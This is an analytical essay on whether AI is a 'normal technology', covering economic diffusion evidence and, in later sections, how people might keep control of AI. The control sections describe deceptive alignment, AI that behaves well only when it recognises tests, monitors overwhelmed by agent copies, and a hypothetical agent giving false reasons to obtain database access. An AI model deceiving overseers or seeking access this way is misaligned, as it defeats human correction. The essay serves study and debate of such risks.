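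Reliability is also a problem. An agent that books 95 out of 100 trips correctly would do impressively well on a test, but a travel company with 10,000 bookings a day would get 500 of them wrong. Developers often find such faults only after people start using the product. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each version had to be reasonably safe before they could put it on more roads and learn from the results.

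Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They conclude that AI spreads very slowly in this kind of work, and they expect regulators to keep it slow.

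### Electric motors in steam factories

Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, and the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates the first electric motors driving factory machinery to about two years later. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Steam engines provided about 80 per cent of factory power at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983), and electricity did not overtake them until about 1920. By 1930 electricity supplied 80 per cent of factory power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

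The delay had much to do with how factories were built. According to History News Network, a steam factory had one huge engine that turned every machine through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around it. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the belts and the floors, and gained little. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. To do this, they had to redesign the factory, change their hiring and training, and give workers more autonomy.

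Productivity followed the same pattern. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, almost 40 years after Edison's first power stations, it grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

Electrification shows that a very useful technology can take decades to bring large benefits, but it is only one case. A factory owner had to buy motors and often a new building, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use a tool once it is available, since they still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much of electricity's 40-year delay came from changing habits and how much from the cost of buildings. That is harder to find out because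 the original census records for individual factories have been lost.

### What "decades" refers to

The "decades" in the forecast are the time AI will take to transform the economy and society, not the time until a model passes a test or people try a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor give no end date. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, two decades would end in 2042, and a delay as long as electricity's would end in the early 2060s.

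A simple formula shows why the later stages matter so much:

economy-wide gain = share of firms using AI × share of their work affected × gain on that work

The latest Census figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is that 25.0 per cent of American firms with employees used AI. To illustrate with otherwise invented figures, if AI affected 10 per cent of the work in those firms and raised the output of that work by 30 per cent, the economy-wide gain would be 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.75 per cent. If every firm used AI to the same extent, the gain would be 3 per cent. If firms then reorganised so that AI affected 40 per cent of their work, the gain would be 12 per cent.

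A gain of 12 per cent over 20 years adds about 0.6 per cent a year to growth, which would be welcome but hardly a shock. The same gain over two years would add almost 6 per cent a year and leave governments very little time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who expect a sudden transformation is largely about which pace is more likely.

The first result is too low because the formula treats all firms as the same size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. If that ratio still held, the 25 per cent of firms now using AI would employ about 44 per cent of workers, and the gain would be 1.3 per cent.

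Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar earlier estimate. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive.

### How many firms use AI?

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best long record of AI use by American firms. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The survey mostly measures adoption, and the trend is easy to misread because the Bureau has changed its question twice.

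| What the Bureau asked about | Two weeks ending | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | Late June 2025 | About 9% |
| AI in any business function | 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| AI in any business function | 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

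The 2025 figure for goods and services comes from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the other figures come from a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. AI use did not nearly double in the second half of 2025. The survey question changed, and a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements, but not to make bread, would probably have answered no to the original question and yes to its replacement.

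The later change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to mean AI. In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but the change in wording is a good reason not to read anything into the small fall in October.

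The survey's wording stayed the same from November 2025 to early October 2026, and business use of AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in those 46 weeks, a rate of about 8 points a year. Growth had already sped up before then. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* estimates that use under the original wording grew by 1.2 points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards, though he used the data to choose the turning point and calls the result exploratory. Use is higher among large firms. Willison calculates that it rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October among firms with at least 250 employees.

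If use kept growing by 8 percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took almost 40 years to provide half of factory power. But the two measures are very different. David's figures are shares of horsepower, whereas a firm can count as using AI in the Census Bureau's survey if one employee used it once in two weeks, which is like counting a steam factory as electrified because it had a single electric motor.

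Surveys that also measure depth of use fit the forecast better. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

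Goldman Sachs found a similar gap among small businesses in August 2026 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). It surveyed 2,473 people who had taken its training programme, so they are not typical owners. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among users, 84 per cent said AI had not changed the size of their workforce.

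Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI, and may no longer overestimate how fast they will adopt it. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares expected use with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent later did.

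### Users, revenue and profits

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, that more than 800 million people used it every week. Electric light spread more slowly. Altman's figure measures adoption but not how much people use ChatGPT, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work.

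Revenue is better evidence of how much customers value using AI, because they have to pay for it. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported a much higher figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), but its sources were unnamed. Reuters relied on a single source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026).

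Even if these reports are somewhat too high, spending on AI is growing far faster than the Census figures for adoption. This is hard to explain unless existing customers are using AI much more heavily, and it is probably the best evidence against a forecast of very slow change. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain. If a bank spends $10 million on OpenAI's products, OpenAI's sales rise by $10 million whether the bank saves $100 million or nothing.

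*The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a company survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. This measures adoption and the beginning of diffusion. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax, closer to a measure of diffusion, stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, although a firm that is still paying to set up its agents may see the benefit a year or two later.

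### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, so its effects should appear first in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

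He and colleagues analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer went from 10 to 13 pull requests a month after starting to use AI, while colleagues without it went from 10 to 11, the researchers would credit AI with about two of the developer's three extra pull requests.

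The company approached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues think AI caused a gain, but they are unsure of its exact size because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

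Ten months is very short compared with the time electrification took. But the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers could spend on it, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound, not an industry average. The gain was also concentrated in newer parts of the code, with almost none in the oldest. Factory owners had a similar problem, because designing a new building for electric motors was much easier than converting an old one.

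Code review suffered as the company sped up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and within months automated reviewers were covering more of them than people were. People increasingly approved the changes they did review without comment. This fits Gwern's argument that faster machines create pressure to remove the human step. It also complicates Narayanan's argument to Mounk in Persuasion. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for, each about a third of the work. If AI did all the writing instantly and nothing else changed, output could rise by only half. A company that wants more has to speed up the other two thirds, and this one did so partly by having people check less.

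The company did not have to undo more changes than before, and the number of later fixes stayed flat. That is somewhat reassuring, but these measures wouldn't reveal a program that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to change in five years.

Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) covers more of the process, from writing code to reaching customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Coding activity measures how much work adopters do with AI, releases measure innovation, and downloads measure whether the new products reach anyone. At the top of that range, AI more than doubled the amount of coding per release.

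Some of that extra coding may have improved the software's quality, which a count of releases would miss. Still, the effect shrank at each stage, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The pull requests at He and colleagues' company measure changes to code, not what customers received, so the company could double its pull requests and still sell no more software.

### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

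One of the main objections to the forecast is that individuals can adopt AI even if their institutions don't. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made this argument in a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote the reply, as Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of a doctor who, like a growing number of his colleagues, regularly types treatment plans into a language model and asks it to check for red flags. Alexander considers this a much deeper use of AI than a tool that only gives the probability of sepsis, and doctors took it up without waiting for their hospitals. Some patients ask the chatbot instead of a doctor. Lawyers have done much the same. Alexander cites a 2024 study in which the use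 of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent, and says the public usually learns of it only when a lawyer cites a nonexistent case.

National surveys offer some support. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with about 18 per cent of firms at the end of that year. Most of this gap may exist because the firms that use AI tend to be large. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18 per cent to 32. The remaining 9 points could reflect employees who use AI without their managers' knowledge, or a difference between the two surveys.

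The objection is right about adoption, because Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how easily a professional can bring a general-purpose chatbot into work where mistakes can do serious harm. Even where a regulator can stop a hospital from buying an unapproved diagnostic system, it can't easily keep a doctor from opening a chatbot on her phone.

It is less convincing about economic transformation. If a doctor spends three minutes checking each plan, her patients may get better care, but she sees no more of them, and the hospital employs as many doctors as before. To treat twice as many patients with the same staff, the hospital would have to change its appointments, records, insurance and rules about who may prescribe what. Harm can come sooner than savings, because bad advice endangers a patient whether or not any hospital has reorganised.

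### Could automated research bypass diffusion?

The other main objection is that AI systems might take over AI research and then improve too fast for the usual delays to matter. This is how *AI 2027* arrives at a forecast that comes due as early as 2027. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises it as a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, followed by an arms race between the United States and China.

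An AI company can use its own agents without finding a customer or persuading a hospital to adopt them. If those agents build better agents that speed up research further, the company could eventually have systems that do the deciding and checking as well as the writing. New firms designed around AI could then replace old ones, so the old ones might never need to reorganise. Mounk raised a version of this with Narayanan, asking whether companies built for AI from the beginning might need far less human judgment.

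Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a cleverer drug designer can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. The argument is strong for medicine but weaker for software, finance or advertising, where a company can test an idea in an afternoon.

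AI companies report that their own research is changing quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a good reason to treat them with caution.

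OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

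These percentages describe how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did a share s of the work would make the whole job 1/(1 − s) times as fast. With s at 26 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and going ten times as fast would require 90 per cent. The present effect could be smaller because AI doesn't instantly finish the work it "leads", although agents might also run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The most important question for *AI 2027* is whether agents can take over the last and hardest part of the work.

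Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this hard part directly. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the results as they would grade a conference submission.

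The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the original authors', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their credits. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

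Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who proposed the normal technology thesis, were among the researchers who ran the test, so they helped to produce evidence in its favour. They published the reviews and released what records they could, which lets others check their judgment. The result may also date quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models.

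Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents have already beaten human experts at research with a fixed numerical target, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also had a checker to verify each attempt. If most progress in AI comes from improving numbers of this kind, agents may speed it up a great deal even if they never write a good conference paper. The rejected papers are a better guide if progress depends more on choosing the right question and recognising a dead end. The published evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

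In a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan called the normal technology framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement (published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan, 2026). This is more cautious than the guide of September 2025, which said the core of the thesis would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

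With this proviso, the framework no longer makes a firm prediction about the case that *AI 2027* describes. But Narayanan also argued in Seoul that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is much easier to test, because if a company does automate its research, employment and productivity figures over the following few years should show whether the rest of the economy still takes decades to catch up.

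## Does the normal technology framing explain why people would stay in control?

Slow diffusion would give people time to adapt, but it would not by itself keep them in control of systems far more capable than today's. In the second part of their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people would stay in control, starting from a distinction between intelligence and power.

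### Intelligence and power

People who expect superintelligence often rank species on a scale of intelligence and put future AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that power, the ability to modify one's environment, matters more. People today differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one more such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

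Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. The danger is that greater capability gives AI systems more power, and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from turning into power. A mediocre model with a bank's passwords has far more power than a brilliant one that can only read one database.

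Critics think this argument avoids the problem. The AI Futures Project cites a partly joking paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. "Larger" might refer to height, weight or volume, which can rank two things differently, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. oliviahelens adds that treating a person and an AI as one unit makes the original claim true by definition, because every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair.

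Narayanan and Kapoor can concede the point about the word "superhuman", since they say it is irrelevant whether AI's capabilities are superhuman. But their argument requires that people still contribute something. They admit that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they attribute this to human slowness and think few real tasks need such speed. oliviahelens replies that speed does not explain why AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, when people had been stuck at about 40. She makes the same point about mathematics, where AI systems have found new proofs for problems people had worked on for years. In both fields, though, people still chose the problems and could check the answers.

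### Control without a breakthrough

Narayanan and Kapoor think most discussion of control focuses on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety to the AI system's own decisions. The other is human approval of every action. Much like Gwern, they expect such approval either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They look for methods in between, most of which engineers already use for other software and machines.

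Several of these methods would have helped the payments company whose agent published a faulty update overnight. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, the agent could have edited and tested the code but not published it. A circuit breaker could have stopped the update once failed payments passed a set number. If the company had made updates reversible, the first engineer to wake up could have restored the previous version. None of these measures depends on what the agent is trying to do, which is the main reason the authors think control needs no technical breakthrough.

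Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Factory work changed in a similar way when people who had made things by hand began to monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. They also quote Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, keep food at the right temperature and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects these tasks to be automated much later than motorway driving. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will cause most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable.

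A supervisor can do this work only if the AI can't consistently outguess her or persuade her to change her mind. Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about each of these abilities.

### Forecasting

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think much of the remaining error in both tasks comes from chance and can't be removed, and that people are already close to the limit this sets.

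The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates irreducible error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a forecaster who says so will score 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. Weighted by their probabilities, these scores average 0.21, and no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to do better.

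Professional forecasters on the site Metaculus score about 0.12, where lower is better, compared with about 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent, according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to chance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of forecasting accuracy should lie at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but researchers later identified "superforecasters", who do much better, and found ways of combining forecasts that do better still. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for such improvements by comparing AI with teams that have tools. They also admit that they don't know how much slack to allow for minor human failings, such as overconfidence, and this uncertainty makes their prediction harder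 to refute.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the models had not competed with anyone live.

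AIs competed with live forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

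The result only partly meets the prediction's conditions. Many of the questions were not geopolitical, and they covered about four months, not years. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and two of them still finished in the top five. Entrants also earned more points the longer they stayed close to the right answer, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But human forecasters already use AI for research. If the losing entrants did, the winner beat people who were using AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

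By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was reporting that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Officials need answers to such questions when they choose between policies.

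A tie is compatible with the prediction, and would even be expected if both people and machines were close to the limit. The test is whether AI now pulls clearly ahead of human teams on political questions. *AI and Its Consequences*, an essay by critics of the prediction, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would outperform most trained people by the end of November 2026, but it specified people working without AI. They are easier to beat than teams with tools, so beating them would not settle whether the prediction is right.

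If the prediction came true, that would not prove much about control either. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* accepts that forecasting may have a ceiling near the human level but expects AI to far surpass people at most other things. It compares the prediction to saying that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck.

### Persuasion

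Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere ran the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

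| Persuaders | Number | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

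The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

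In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

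These results meet the prediction's condition that the human persuaders be highly trained, but not its condition about self-interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this objection in 2025 to an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. oliviahelens thinks the prediction is on its way to being falsified, and points to people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are a serious reason for concern, but they don't show whether a trained person would have been more or less persuasive.

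The experiments do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas and that people are nearly as persuasive as it is possible to be. In text conversations, slowness appears to account for most of people's disadvantage against AI. The debaters could not copy and paste, though, so they could not use AI to write faster, and the experiments don't show how persuasive people would be with that help.

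The condition about self-interest is also too narrow to show that people would keep control, because an AI that can mislead people about what their interests require doesn't need to persuade them to act against those interests. Suppose an agent asks its supervisor for access to a customer database and gives her a long list of reasons, several of them false. She could approve the request believing that it serves both her employer and herself.

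### Speed and copies

The AI Futures Project doubts that AI will spread slowly, and it also argues that people could lose control even without superintelligence. Even if AI never surpassed the most brilliant humans, it could run many times faster, and companies could make as many copies as they liked. oliviahelens asks readers to imagine a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed.

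Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that when a task is too fast for people, only the parts that need speed should be automated. In nuclear power stations, for example, narrow automatic systems make the fastest adjustments while people control the plant as a whole. They also argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Such limits would still hold if an agent were copied, so if one agent can't authorise payments, a thousand copies of it can't either.

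AI systems can, however, produce far more work than people can check. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system and each takes a step every 30 seconds, which makes 120,000 steps an hour. If an automatic monitor refers one step in a thousand to a single reviewer, she gets 120 an hour and has 30 seconds for each. If it refers one in ten thousand, she has five minutes for each, but she has to trust the monitor about the other 9,999 in every 10,000.

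Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of arrangement, in which simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones and pass difficult cases to people. It fits their forecast that more human work will consist of control. But machines would then do most of the checking, and whether the person was really in control would depend on how well those machines filtered the cases that reached her.

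### Deception

Monitoring an agent is even harder if it is trying to deceive the monitor. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during testing and early use, then does harm once it has enough power. The AI Futures Project illustrates the difficulty with computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore check their own staff's loyalty, however good their computer security is. The AI Futures Project accepts that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but thinks people will need AI that doesn't want to harm them beyond that point.

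Narayanan and Kapoor, who revised parts of their position in September 2026, called deception "a mere engineering problem" in 2025, though an important one. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's internal workings and can use AI to detect it. They also argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

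This is a good answer to the fear that a system will take orders too literally, but a poor one to the fear that it will deceive people. If a system fails at random, 3,000 trials without a failure give about 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But a system that recognises trials and behaves well only in them would also pass all 3,000.

Examining the model's internal workings is more promising because it doesn't rely on behaviour, but oliviahelens objects that models largely become harder to interpret as they become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the method's value depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in the research. Their claim that control needs no breakthrough is therefore weakest here. It is stronger for limits on access, which work whether or not the agent is deceptive, as long as it can't get around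 them or persuade someone to lift them.

### Who maintains the limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to maintain most of these limits because accidents are expensive. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators helped because they could revoke licences.

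Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently from cars. When a car hits someone, people can usually tell which company made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early and regulate where market forces fail. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although oliviahelens points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely.

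She also doubts that the market will make AI developers careful. Many people at the leading companies believe that the best way to prevent a catastrophe is to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else does, which gives even the most safety-conscious among them a reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described similar failures in other chatbots and attributed them to poor testing, but they noted that the chatbots' uses were not highly consequential.

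Their argument therefore works best where a failure is visible, people can trace it to a company, and society can recover from it. The company then bears the consequences of its mistake and others learn from it. Where the harm falls on outsiders or the first failure is a disaster, they have to assume that regulators or other institutions will act in time. The guide says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which both describes where the limits are and recommends where they should be. Being external doesn't keep a limit in place, because the people who set it can also remove it.

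An AI system often gains power because a manager lets it do something, such as move money, after a rival company has done the same. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest many ways to restrict what the system can do, but whether the manager uses them depends on what an accident would cost the company and on what the law requires.

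## What laws and policies follow from each framing?

A law can influence that manager by making the company pay for accidents or by banning risky arrangements in advance. Legislators who accept different framings will want different laws because they expect different sources of danger. Those who see AI as a tool worry about careless makers and users, while those who expect superintelligence worry about the system itself.

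### Who answers for a tool?

If AI is a tool, the law can hold its maker or user responsible, as it would for a crane. Bryson opposed legal personhood for machines for this reason. In March 2026 a coalition of left-wing, right-wing and religious campaigners demanded a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Criminal liability goes further than the tool framing requires, since the maker of a defective crane usually has to pay damages rather than serve a prison sentence.

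The announcement coincided with an advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, whose critics accuse it of AI "doomerism". The ban on personhood also appeals to people with that outlook, since anyone who fears that AI will have goals of its own has a strong reason not to let it own property or sign contracts.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a chatbot could be legally responsible for its own statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

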